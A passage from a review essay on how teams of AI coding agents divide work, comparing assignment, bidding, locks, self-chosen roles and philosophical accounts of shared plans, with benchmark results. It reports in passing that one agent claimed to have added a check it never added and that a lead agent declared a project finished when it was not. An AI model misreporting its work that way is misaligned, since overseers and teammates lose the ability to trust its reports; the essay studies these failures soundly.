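Agreeing was often not enough either. In 61% of the contradictory runs in which the agents reached a concrete agreement, their edits still conflicted. Some pairs agreed on a design and then both wrote it, with different variable names or punctuation. In other pairs, each agent left the merging to the other or avoided the disputed code. They had agreed on what the program should do, but not on who would write it. Mediratta and colleagues used a very small model to combine the code, so a better tool might have rescued some of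 these runs.

### Information or assignment

When each agent also got the other's request and was told that both requests had to work in the end, success on contradictory pairs rose to 56%, close to the single agent's 62%. This condition gave the agents a shared goal as well as the information they had lacked, so the improvement may not come from information alone. It is therefore less clear evidence against the need for assignments than it seems.

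But the informed agents used their information to assign responsibility. In 85% of their conversations about contradictory pairs, they named one agent as the owner of the disputed code, and clashes between their edits became much rarer. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. This comparison is weak because only about seven runs had no owner, but it fits the failures of agents who had agreed only on a design.

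Taking turns did almost as well, at 54%, for less than half the cost. The agents sent no messages, and neither saw the other's request. Taking turns counts as assignment because the schedule, which the experimenters chose, gives all the code to one agent at a time. The second agent has to fit its work to the existing code, and the first can't change the code during the second's turn. Turn-taking also supplies some information, since the second agent can read the first one's code. The assignment alone therefore doesn't account for the result.

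The open models succeeded on 60% of contradictory pairs when one agent went first and on 46% when the other did. Whoever sets the schedule therefore has to choose the right order, whereas on the beach either rescuer would do.

When Mediratta and colleagues let agents see the history of who had changed what, overwriting doubled, from 15% to 30% of handovers. The researchers had expected the history to make agents respect each other's work more. They counted a handover as an overwrite if the second agent deleted at least half of the lines the first had just added. The transcripts suggest that agents often took the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own task and replaced them. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as part of the existing program and built on it.

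Overall success fell only slightly when agents could see the history, from 54% to 50% for Opus 4.8 and from 60% to 53% for the open models. But the second agent needed to know which lines to leave alone, and a record of who wrote each line doesn't include that.

Central delegation does not guarantee success. On contradictory pairs, the open models did worse with an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job and gives the parts to others (46%), than when two agents took turns (60%). Two open-model agents also did worse than a single agent when each had the other's request and could send messages.

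Mediratta and colleagues do not think taking turns can work in large organisations, because with a hundred agents each might have to wait for 99 others. If a turn took ten minutes, the last agent would wait sixteen and a half hours. This is a serious objection to one queue for a whole codebase, but a weaker one to separate queues for separate pieces of code, because then only agents that want the same piece have to wait. The amount of waiting would depend on how often requests clash, which can't be estimated from ParallACT because Mediratta and colleagues picked pairs that were bound to interact.

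They have the same worry about agents who settle ownership by talking. In 15% of the informed conversations about contradictory pairs, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew. This can work with two agents, but not in a whole company, where there is too much work for one agent.

### Three ways for teammates to fail

In ParallACT, agents start with separate requests and often don't know about each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had earlier tested agents who knew they were teammates. In each of 652 tasks, two agents were each assigned a different feature to add to the same program. They worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. Agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half the rate of a single agent assigned both features.

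Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts and sorted the causes into three kinds:

- **Expectation (42%).** An agent has clearly said what it is doing, but its partner carries on as if it weren't. In one case, an agent announced where it would insert some code, and its partner wrote a program in which that code did not exist.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent doesn't do what it promised. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing.
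- **Communication (26%).** The agents never exchange what they need to know. One agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer.

A better channel would mainly help with communication failures. Expectation failures are mistakes in reasoning about a partner's plans, and ideal agents would not make them. Most of these failures therefore reflect the models' limits and provide little evidence about what communication could do for perfect reasoners.

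Messages reduced clashes between edits but did not significantly improve success. The agents often agreed on which lines each would edit without agreeing on what the code should do. Timing also seemed to matter, since edits clashed in 29% of attempts when an agent's first message contained a plan, compared with 52% otherwise. In the successful attempts, Khatua and colleagues sometimes saw agents divide up the roles or files and confirm the division, so the agents had again assigned responsibilities themselves.

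On 46 tasks also tried with larger teams, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each pair of agents had an independent 68.6% chance of working together successfully, success would have fallen further, to 32% with three agents (three pairs) and 10% with four (six pairs). Some of the decline probably had nothing to do with coordination, because each extra agent presumably added another feature to get right.

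### Whether newer models are closing the gap

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares one agent with pairs running the same model on 47 of the CooperBench tasks. The single agent completed 26, and ordinary pairs still did worse. Du and colleagues also found that 183 of the original 652 tasks were broken. The original success rates were therefore probably too low, but broken tasks should lower the rates for both single agents and pairs.

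Opus 4.8's results on ParallACT do not show a clear improvement either. Pairs of Opus 4.8 agents that could exchange messages reached about a third of the single agent's success rate on contradictory requests and about three-quarters on complementary ones. ParallACT and CooperBench contain different tasks, so these figures can't establish a trend. The newest models tested were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, and later models may coordinate better.

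The gap closes when teams have enforced rules as well as messages. Du and colleagues' system, Relic, lets agents turn repeated problems into shared rules. A rule might require an independent review whenever someone changes an interface, the part of a program that other parts rely on. The rule specifies who is responsible and what evidence they must provide, and software enforces it. Pairs with such rules completed 28 of the 47 tasks, slightly more than the single agent.

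Enforcement seems to account for part of the benefit. In another of Du and colleagues' experiments, new agents scored 25.4% for correct behaviour without inherited rules, 34.6% when they could read the rules, and 41.2% when software also enforced them.

Fixed roles have helped some models more than others. In *TeamBench* (2026), which prevents agents from stepping outside their roles, Claude Opus 4.7 scored only slightly higher as a team (37.8%) than alone (35.6%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 points as a team, while GPT-5.4 Mini lost about 4. Models that did badly alone tended to gain the most, so a team can compensate for an agent's weakness but may not help a strong agent much.

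In *AECP*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that assigning the parts of a program is not enough to make a team work. A lead agent gave each module, or part of the program, one owner. In some teams, the owners then coordinated through ordinary messages. In others, they had to record how the rest of the program could use their modules, and software rejected finished code that visibly contradicted the record. If an owner changed the record, the agents who relied on it had to read the new version before they could finish.

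On average across several models, including Opus 4.8, teams with these checks passed 28.2% more tests than teams with ordinary messages and 10.6% more than a single agent. Teams with ordinary messages therefore did worse than a single agent, even though every module had an owner. Both kinds of team divided the modules the same way, so the improvement came from how owners shared information and kept their parts compatible.

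## Claiming tasks compared with being given them

In Xue and colleagues' teams, a lead agent decided who would own each part of the program. The agents could instead have bid for the parts, or each could have taken one from a public list. All three methods can give each part one owner, but they differ in who decides and in what happens to a task that no agent would choose.

An orchestrator is the most familiar method. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes first doing this job himself, running several AI agents at once that could not see one another, so he had to remember which agent was changing which code. He then gave each project an orchestrator that creates the other agents and assigns their work, but builds nothing itself.

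In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of language models as orchestrators, the models were better at creating and assigning subtasks than at combining the results, so assigning work may not be the hardest part of an orchestrator's job.

### Bidding for a contract

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, proposed a way for a network of computers to divide work without a central orchestrator. His example is a network that tracks vehicles over a wide area. Some of its computers have sensors, and others have the processing power to interpret what the sensors pick up. A task finds a taker in five steps:

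1. A computer with a task becomes its manager and announces it. The announcement describes the task briefly and specifies who may bid, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes. Here, bidders must have sensors and be in the manager's area.
2. Each computer checks whether it is eligible and ranks the task against others on offer. A sensor computer prefers the nearest manager.
3. A computer with nothing else to do bids for the task it ranks highest. Its bid gives its position and lists its sensors.
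4. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract, either as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives or after the deadline. In this case it picks several contractors, which together cover its area with a suitable mix of sensors.
5. The contractor does the work and reports back. It can also split the task and become the manager of the parts.

Smith calls this mutual selection because the contractor chooses where to bid and the manager chooses among the bidders. Bids are binding, so a computer that has bid for several tasks may win them all and have to queue them. Smith could have let computers refuse awards, but that would have required more messages.

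If nobody bids, the task still belongs to the manager, who can ask the others to say at once why they didn't bid. If they are all busy, the manager can wait and announce the task again. If they are all ineligible, it can relax the requirements. It can also do the task itself. If a contractor breaks down, the manager can notice and offer the task to someone else. This protects well against the neglect that occurs when a task belongs to everyone.

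The bids exist to inform the manager, so a manager that already knew every computer's position and sensors would not need them. Smith allows for this with "directed contracts". A manager that knows which computer is suitable sends it the award without announcing the task, and the computer accepts or gives a reason for refusing. Full knowledge can therefore replace the bidding, but someone still has to make the award.

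The protocol also requires each task to start with one manager. In Smith's network, the manager is the computer that generated the task. In Goodin's beach example, hundreds of people see the swimmer at the same moment, and if they all invited bids, they would be no closer to choosing a rescuer.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies the protocol to language models, which bid by estimating how well they would do a task. Because these estimates are often too high, the guide recommends also considering the models' past success on similar tasks. *DEALS* (2026) mentions newer systems in which agents bid a price for work. Its own agents pass tasks to their neighbours instead, which avoids extra calls to the language model.

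### Locks and leases

An agent can also take a task without a manager assigning it. It claims the task by publicly marking it as its own. Programmers call this mark a lock, or a lease if it expires.

UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of course slides, gives a simple example. An agent claims a task by creating a folder with the task's name. Any other agent that tries to create the same folder gets an error and picks another task. Anna and Ben could both shout "I'll go!" at the same moment and still not know who should go, but when two agents try to create the same folder at the same moment, only one succeeds. This works even for identical agents, and it doesn't matter which one succeeds.

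An agent that claims a task assigns it to itself. As with an assignment from someone else, that agent becomes responsible for the task and the others must keep out. But the folder that marks the claim doesn't physically prevent other agents from editing the same code, so the claim works only if they know what the folder means and respect it.

An agent may also claim a task and then crash, leaving the task locked and undone. A lease limits the delay because it expires unless the agent renews it. A longer lease makes other agents wait longer to take over after a crash, but a short one may expire while a slow agent is still working, and a second agent may then start the same task.

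*Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) simulated the effect of claiming tasks on 32 simple programs, which were not language models. The programs repeatedly picked tasks from a fixed pool. In the first condition, they picked freely. In the second, they had to lock a task before working on it. In the third, they also checked a shared record and skipped tasks that another program had finished.

| Condition | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
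|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Locks | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Locks and a record of finished work | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

With locks alone, most of the repetition remained. A lock prevents two programs from doing a task at the same time, but once one program finishes and releases its lock, another can lock the same task and do it again.

Sarkar concludes that locks and a shared record are both necessary, but the simulation doesn't quite show this because no group had the record without the locks. The missing comparison matters for fully informed agents, who would already know which tasks were finished. Locks would presumably still help them, since two agents with this knowledge could still start the same unfinished task at the same time, but the simulation cannot show how much.

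The programs also backed off whenever another program held the lock. Sarkar's leases are only advisory, so a real agent could ignore them, and the simulation did not measure what happens when one does.

### Preassigned and self-organising teams

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared assigned tasks with self-chosen ones in teams of real language models. Each team had one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The teams wrote a library of mathematical functions, analysed simulated data and wrote code for an image. Each job had twenty subtasks. In one experiment the agents received their subtasks in advance, and in the other they claimed subtasks themselves and could discuss who should do what.

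The median team with preassigned tasks worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. The median for self-organising teams was 0.88, which is slower than one agent working alone. They also failed a median of 19 tests along the way, compared with 4 for preassigned teams. Sometimes two agents edited the same file at once and silently overwrote each other's work. At other times, an agent rewrote a file that a teammate had finished earlier, or started a subtask before the one it depended on was ready. Self-organising teams also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without completing anything.

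Preassigned teams lost more time to slow members. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how far behind the average the slowest agent finished in each round. The median gap was 2.64 seconds in preassigned teams and 1.42 seconds in self-organising ones, where a fast agent could pick up tasks that a slow one had not reached. Preassigned teams cannot shift work this way unless someone revises the assignments.

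The experiment compares nearly ideal assignment with rather disorderly claiming. The researchers had specified which subtasks depended on which, and the teams' times did not include the work of dividing up the subtasks. The self-organising teams had no clear protocol for claiming tasks. Teams with a real orchestrator would probably do worse than the preassigned teams, and agents that used locks reliably might do better than the self-organising ones.

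How much any team could gain also depended on the job. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, says that if a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, s workers can speed it up by at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested three versions of each job, which were 90%, 50% and 20% parallel. With five agents, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times respectively. On the least parallel version, even teams with preassigned tasks averaged only 1.13 times the speed of one agent, and they used 5.8 times as many tokens. The limit is so low for these jobs that no division of the work could speed them up much, even if the agents followed it perfectly.

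### Sixteen agents with one bug

Two software projects from early 2026 illustrate the effects that claiming tasks can have. Neither was a controlled experiment, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git rejected one agent's claim, and that agent had to choose another. There was no orchestrator to assign tasks, and agents usually took whatever problem seemed most obvious next.

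This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was effectively one huge task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Fifteen of the sixteen agents now added nothing, although they could all see what was wrong.

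Carlini responded by splitting the failure into parts that agents could investigate separately. GCC, an established compiler, could already compile the kernel correctly, so each agent compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the agent's selection. If it failed, the agent could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again until it had narrowed down the cause. Different agents now found different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files together, and finding those required a further search through pairs.

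The agents could only claim tasks as small as the pieces the work had been divided into, and here a person had to work out how to divide it. Carlini also gave some agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code, writing documentation and criticising the overall design. An agent looking for the next obvious problem might never claim jobs like these.

### Hard tasks that nobody takes

The software company Cursor had more trouble letting agents claim tasks. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the company began with agents of equal status, which used a shared file to see what others were doing and claim tasks. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, but some forgot to release the lock and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents worked about as fast as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

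One lock can slow a whole team down because only one agent can hold it at a time. If each agent needs the lock for a fraction f of its working time, the team can work at most 1/f times as fast as a single agent, however large it is. If waiting for the lock is the only reason a team works no faster than two or three agents, each agent must need the lock for between a third and a half of its working time. Carlini's agents had a separate file for each task, so a claim on one task did not hold up claims on the others.

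Cursor then removed the lock and let agents read the file freely, rejecting an agent's edit only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but a more serious problem remained. The agents avoided difficult tasks in favor of small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project.

Better locks would not have solved this problem, because a lock only determines which of several willing agents gets a task. That prevents duplicate work but doesn't get anyone to take a task that no agent wants. Smith's protocol has a manager to deal with such tasks, whereas agents choosing from a public list can each leave the hard ones to the others.

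Cursor solved this by giving agents different roles, though it took several attempts. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes a version with a planner, workers, and a lead agent responsible for carrying out the plan. It was too rigid because the other agents had to wait for the slowest worker. In the next version, a single agent planned, handed out tasks, reviewed code and merged the results. It became overloaded, did work itself instead of delegating it, and declared the project finished when it was not.

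In the final version, a main planner is responsible for the whole project and can make other planners responsible for parts of it. The planners create tasks but write no code. Workers claim the tasks and finish them, and the main planner does not know which worker has taken which. Hundreds of agents worked this way for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser.

Cursor therefore ended up assigning responsibility for each part of the project, including its hard problems. It used something close to claiming for small, specific tasks, where it made little difference which worker took which.

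Planners can duplicate work too. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that planners unaware of each other sometimes built the same thing in different ways in different parts of the code. In an updated system, planners have to make design decisions themselves and ensure that the same question isn't settled in two parts of the project. Workers whose edits clashed tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own, much like the agents in ParallACT, so a neutral agent now merges the edits.

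Cursor tested the old and new systems by having each build a database program from its 835-page manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced over 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours, and its code included three separate packages for handling the same database language. The new system produced fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. But Cursor also changed many other things, including the version-control software, so the better division of decisions can explain only part of the improvement.

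### Agents that choose their own roles

The best evidence against assigned roles comes from *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026), which compared four ways of organising a team. The tasks were made-up business problems, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. A language model marked the solutions, and Dochkina converted the marks to a scale from 0.25 to 1. The table shows the scores for teams of eight copies of GPT-4.1-mini.

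| How the team settles roles | Score |
|---|---|
| A coordinator assigns them, and everyone else works at the same time | 0.640 |
| Agents work in a fixed order, see all the finished work so far and choose their own roles | 0.724 |
| Agents announce the roles they intend to take, then all make a final choice at once | 0.510 |
| Agents all choose at once, knowing only who did what on earlier tasks | 0.503 |

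In larger teams of 16, the fixed order with self-chosen roles beat the coordinator by 14% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by about 12% with two openly available models.

This is an advantage over an orchestrator, but it does not show that agents can do without assignment. The two methods in which all agents chose at once scored well below the coordinator, and Dochkina found that agents who could not see one another's current work duplicated roles. Announcing intentions first hardly helped, perhaps because agents could all change their minds at the same time. The winning method avoids this problem by giving each agent a turn, but the experimenter assigned the turns, as in ParallACT.

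The queue also gave agents more information. The coordinator's workers could not see one another's results, whereas an agent late in the queue could read all the earlier results and fill the gaps. None of the four methods combined assigned roles with a fixed order, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of choosing a role from the benefit of seeing finished work. The queue is also slow because its agents work one after another.

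Robots with different bodies may have more reason to decide for themselves. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), robots that coordinated directly generally did better than robots under a central language-model planner. The planner had to process so much compressed information at once that it could assign the same job twice or give a robot a job its body was unsuited to. A planner that could handle all the information would not have this problem.

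Agents can also respond to the state of the work without claiming tasks. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) proposes a system like this modelled on termites, which build where earlier termites have left scented material. This approach suits agents that are spread out or see different parts of the work. But a signal that attracts one agent will also attract its identical copies, as the kernel bug did, unless chance or position separates them.

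### When claiming is enough

Claims work best on a list of separate tasks. UT Austin's slides treat two tasks as independent if neither changes a file the other reads or changes. They add that even tasks in different files can depend on a shared design that is still changing. The slides recommend a shared queue when many tasks are ready to start and have strong tests, and a lead agent when the division of work has to change as the agents learn more.

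However, a job that divides easily is not enough by itself. Mieczkowski and colleagues' self-organising teams fell furthest behind on the most parallel jobs, where assignment could help most. In the tool described in Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, software provides some of the order those teams lacked. A lead agent creates a task list and can assign the tasks or let teammates claim them. Locks prevent two agents from claiming the same task, and an agent cannot claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. The feature was still experimental in late 2026. For sequential work and edits to the same file, Anthropic advised using a single session, or helpers that report to it.

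Other systems from late 2026 also mix the methods. In *Instant Software Factories* (2026), some agents post problems on a shared board and others fix them, but a manager agent assigns tasks and sets priorities. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes named agents that split a task and coordinate on a message board, while a separate agent checks their work.

Larger teams need more structure if their members have to talk to one another. Mieczkowski and colleagues' self-organising teams used more tokens as they grew but did not get faster. Dochkina's finding that quality did not drop between 64 and 256 self-organising agents seems to contradict this, but that test used the simplest tasks, with only three to five steps. About 45% of the agents in the largest teams also did nothing, which left fewer agents to coordinate.

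More capable models may need less instruction about their roles. Dochkina directly compared free and fixed roles in teams of eight. With free roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 3.5% better and the weaker GLM-5 did 9.6% worse. The gain for Sonnet is small, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

Copies of a more capable model can still all have the same idea. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, gave GPT-6.1 Sol 23 hard mathematical problems. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and a team that worked in organised phases solved 78%. Lattimer and colleagues found that a simple system tends to stick to one line of reasoning, while their phased system explores alternatives. The phased system also has a team check each promising answer, which may explain part of the improvement.

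## Shared plans as changing assignments

Friends who cook dinner together usually manage without an orchestrator or a task list. They agree to make the meal and decide who chops and who stirs as they go. They have a shared plan, a set of linked intentions and beliefs by which several agents pursue one goal and decide who does what. If agents with a shared plan can always divide the work this way, perhaps they don't need assigned responsibilities.

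To test this, we need to find when a task in a shared plan becomes one person's. Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe see two swimmers in trouble. One is too far out to swim to, but one person can row out in a boat that is on the sand. The other is closer, and one rescuer with a float can bring him in, though two would be faster. All three row and swim equally well and stand equally close to the boat. The best plan is for one of them to row while the other two take the float.

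### Intentions that fit together

The philosopher Michael Bratman builds shared intentions out of personal ones. On his 1993 account, the three rescuers share an intention to save the swimmers if two conditions hold. First, each intends that they save the swimmers together, and that they do so because of everyone's intentions and through subplans that fit. Second, all of this is common knowledge. Subplans fit if people can carry them all out together. Anna's plan to row fits with Ben's plan to take the float, but it would not fit if Ben planned to row the same boat. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, an essay on Bratman's 2014 book, explains that he also requires people to respond to one another's subplans and actions as they go.

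Sharing the intention does not by itself make anyone responsible for the boat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* point out that Bratman's account of shared intention requires people only to intend that their subplans fit together, so they could share the intention and still completely fail to make them fit. Anna becomes responsible for the boat only when the three settle on subplans in which she rows.

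Bratman's theory is also narrower than the claim that shared plans make assignment unnecessary. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman 2008) limits it to small groups where nobody has authority over the others, such as two people singing a duet, and excludes an orchestra with a conductor. Thomas Smith (2014), reviewing the later book, adds that it sets aside legal institutions and groups whose members change. The theory therefore doesn't cover a lifeguard who is appointed by the town and hands over to a colleague at the end of her shift. Scott Shapiro has since extended the idea of planning to law, however.

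### From a partial plan to a full one

In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) give a more detailed account, called SharedPlans. They distinguish intending *to* do something from intending *that* something happen. If Anna intends to row, she is committed to rowing and believes she can. Ben can intend that Anna row without rowing himself or knowing how. He is then committed to helping her row, for example by telling her she is off course, and to not getting in her way.

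A group has a full SharedPlan when its members agree on all the steps and every step has someone with a complete plan for doing it. The others need not know the details of that person's plan, but they must believe she can do the step and intend that she do it. Groups usually start with a partial SharedPlan, in which some steps may be missing and some tasks may not yet be assigned to anyone. While the boat has no rower, each of the three intends that somebody row it, so each has a reason to volunteer or to persuade one of the others.

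Rowing the boat becomes Anna's task when she intends to row and the other two intend that she does. So a full SharedPlan assigns every step, and the group makes its partial plan full partly by assigning the steps that remain. The group can leave a task open for a while, but it must assign the task before the plan is full.

### The duty to tell the others

*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) compares ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by following signs and rules, but they are not a team, whereas drivers in a convoy have decided to get somewhere together. If one of them discovers that the bridge ahead is closed, it would be odd for her to turn back without telling the others.

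Cohen and Levesque explain this with the concept of a joint persistent goal. A team has such a goal when its members mutually believe that they have not yet reached it, mutually know that they all want to reach it, and mutually believe that each will stay committed until they all know that it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. A member who privately learns that one of these conditions holds may stop pursuing the goal, but she must then try to make what she has learned mutually known. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes stress in *On Acting Together* (1990) that the theory therefore predicts what team members will often need to tell one another.

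Everyone who joins the team takes on this duty, and whoever makes the discovery must act on it. If Chloe sees that the nearer swimmer has reached the beach by himself, she has to tell Ben before he swims out. If all the agents knew everything, and knew that they all knew it, she would have nothing to report. But a joint persistent goal does not determine who rows either, and people equally committed to a goal can still choose steps that cancel each other out.

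### Claims on one another

On Bratman's account, the rescuers need not owe each other anything. Margaret Gilbert, in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, thinks that accounts like his miss something, because people who intend to do something together are obligated to one another to do their parts. She bases this obligation on joint commitment, which people create together and normally cannot cancel alone. If Anna stops rowing halfway and goes home, Ben and Chloe can complain that she has let down both them and the swimmer.

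*A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (2026) formalizes an example in which three friends have committed to going to a party. One of them violates the commitment if she decides not to go and doesn't tell the others, or if she stops answering the group chat.

On Gilbert's account, the rescuers acquire obligations when they commit to the rescue, possibly before anyone has a role. If so, Ben and Chloe can demand that Anna do her part, but not that she row, because rowing is not yet her part. Agents who care only about the result would have little use for complaints, but they would still plan around what the others had committed to do.

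### One rescue, step by step

Now suppose Anna takes the boat but hurts her wrist pushing it off and can no longer row. Ben and Chloe are in the shallows with the float, equally close to the boat. One of them has to turn back while the other goes on alone. If both turn back, the nearer swimmer may drown, and if neither does, the one farther out will.

| Step | Knowledge needed | Decision needed | Reliance needed |
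|---|---|---|---|
| The three adopt the goal of saving both swimmers | Both are in trouble, and all three want to help | To commit to the rescue | Each counts on the others to stay in |
| They choose one rower and two people with the float | The distances and what the boat can do | None, since one plan is best | Each expects the others to follow it |
| Anna takes the boat | Who can row | Yes, since any of the three would do | Ben and Chloe leave the boat alone |
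| Anna hurts her wrist | Ben and Chloe must learn that she cannot row | None | They stop counting on her |
| Ben takes the boat | Who can still row, and who can be spared | Yes, since Ben and Chloe would do equally well | Chloe goes on alone with the float |
| Both swimmers reach the beach | All three must learn that the rescue is over | None | Each can stop without letting the others down |

Full knowledge settles the first column but not the two choices of rower. If each of the three decided independently whether to take the boat, with a one-in-three chance of taking it, exactly one would take it 44% of the time. If Ben and Chloe then tossed separate coins after the injury, exactly one would turn back half the time. Both choices would be right in only 22% of rescues, even though all three shared a goal and knew all the facts. Team reasoning would not improve this rate, because the best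 plans are equally good for the team.

### Helicopters that waited for a crashed scout

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes what happened when software agents had roles but no general model of teamwork. The agents piloted simulated attack helicopters in military exercises. At first, programmers wrote separate coordination rules for each situation they could foresee, such as a rule that a scout must report after inspecting the battle position.

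This worked with two or three pilots but failed repeatedly as the missions grew. In one exercise in 1995–96, a scout flew ahead and crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the orders accidentally assigned nobody to scout, and again everyone waited. A commander who had finished fighting flew home alone and left the company at the battle position. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, who then planned a long detour around it.

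Tambe replaced the special rules with a general program called STEAM, which builds mainly on joint persistent goals and borrows from SharedPlans. Before a joint activity starts, a leader proposes it and every member confirms. Afterwards, no member can drop the activity without telling the others. STEAM also represents which roles an activity cannot do without. When such a role fails, the agents fill it again in four steps:

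1. They look for members or subteams able to take over.
2. They rule out any whose current role is itself indispensable.
3. A remaining candidate takes the role and announces this to the team.
4. The substitute drops any old duties that conflict with the new role.

On the beach, Ben and Chloe would both pass the second step, because one person with the float is enough. The four steps don't determine which of them should take the boat. A leader could decide, or one of them could be first to announce that they're taking it, but two identical candidates might both announce this at once.

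STEAM agents also have to decide whether a message is worth sending. A pilot who notices that an activity has ended reports it only if

τ × M > C,

where τ is the probability that the others don't already know, M is the cost of the confusion if they don't, and C is the cost of the message. If the confusion would cost twenty times as much as the message, for example, the pilot should report whenever τ is above 5%. Tambe used only rough values such as "low" and "high".

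For fully informed agents with common knowledge, τ is zero, so they stop making these reports. But STEAM has a second test, based on the probability that the team is not yet committed to the same activity. Tambe sets that probability high when an agent has picked at random among equally good activities, since its teammates may have picked another. Fully informed agents would therefore still have a reason to talk when their options were tied, but not when one option was best.

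In benchmark runs, the new program handled every kind of failure Tambe had listed. When the orders left out the scouts, another subteam took over. When the only scout had crashed, no repair was possible, but the company recognised this and flew home. Tambe also tested teams of four under six sets of conditions, including poor visibility and more costly messages. Teams using STEAM's message rule completed the mission every time. Teams that always communicated did too, but they sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. Teams that communicated very little got stuck.

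STEAM's coordination rules also worked for a second helicopter mission without additions, so they were not just fixes for the first. However, Tambe compared STEAM mainly with his own earlier program and with versions of STEAM that sent more or fewer messages, not with a team under a central dispatcher. STEAM also relied on a leader to settle disagreements, so its success doesn't show that shared plans can replace authority.

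### Shared plans for language models

Some recent systems give language-model agents a plan they can all read and change. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) tested one called LATTE on teams of five. A lead agent drew up a chart of subtasks, their dependencies and who had each one. Workers could add subtasks they discovered and claim any that were ready. The lead could also assign subtasks, and in 36% of trials it took one back from a stalled worker.

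Teams with this changing chart scored 79.7% for accuracy across three kinds of job, while teams whose lead fixed all the assignments at the start scored 57.6%. The difference was largest in debugging, where the scores were 100% and 44%. When the agents had to write functions that were all known in advance, both kinds of team scored about 40%. So the main benefit probably came from adding work that the lead could not foresee. A fully informed lead could have drawn the right chart at the start, though it might still have needed to reassign a stalled worker's task.

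Teams of equals without a chart scored 73.9%, not significantly worse than LATTE's teams. But they overwrote one another's work 35.4 times per trial, compared with 4.3 for LATTE's teams, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Showing who had which subtask seems to have prevented a lot of waste without much affecting whether the job got done.

A plan that agents cannot revise may even make a team perform worse. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents on long tasks in an online role-playing game, such as mining ore and forging it into weapons. Agents running Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 22.9% of the time when they could not communicate. Their success rate fell to 17.6% when each also received a plan written by people and carried out its own part, still without communicating. Ordinary teams, which could chat but had no such plan, succeeded 52.0% of the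 time.

Shu and colleagues explain that agents with a fixed plan got stuck waiting for steps that teammates had not finished. That is plausible, but the first two percentages are consistent with samples of only about 35 tasks, so the harm may reflect a difference of only two tasks. The benefit of communication is much clearer.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on which part of a shared plan produces its benefit. With no lead agent, the first agent to start reserves part of the job for itself and lists other parts for its peers, who claim them and post findings to a shared log. On ten long tasks, two agents running Claude Opus 5.5 worked 2.02 times as fast as one, and two running GPT-6 Astra worked 1.54 times as fast as one.

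Mao and colleagues then hid who had claimed each part and whether that agent was still running. The agents could still share their findings, but the pairs fell to 0.82 and 0.87 times the speed of a single agent. Hiding this information slowed them more than removing the shared log or delaying the findings did. In one unmodified run with four agents, an agent stopped its search and worked on something else when it saw that another agent had just claimed the same search. The agents could divide the work without anyone appointing them, but they needed to see who was responsible for each part.

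*Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) points out that writing a plan down does not keep it up to date. In *When the Plan Changes*, Kim, Agichtein and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of three whose goal could change partway through, for instance from repairing a water network to delivering bottled water. When it did, only one member was told at first. With enough time, scripted agents that adopted new goals and passed on the news finished all 36 test cases. Otherwise identical agents that did not pass on the news finished 12, as did agents that passed it on but did not adopt the new goal themselves. Because the agents were scripted, these results show what the cases required but do not measure how often language models fail to do it.

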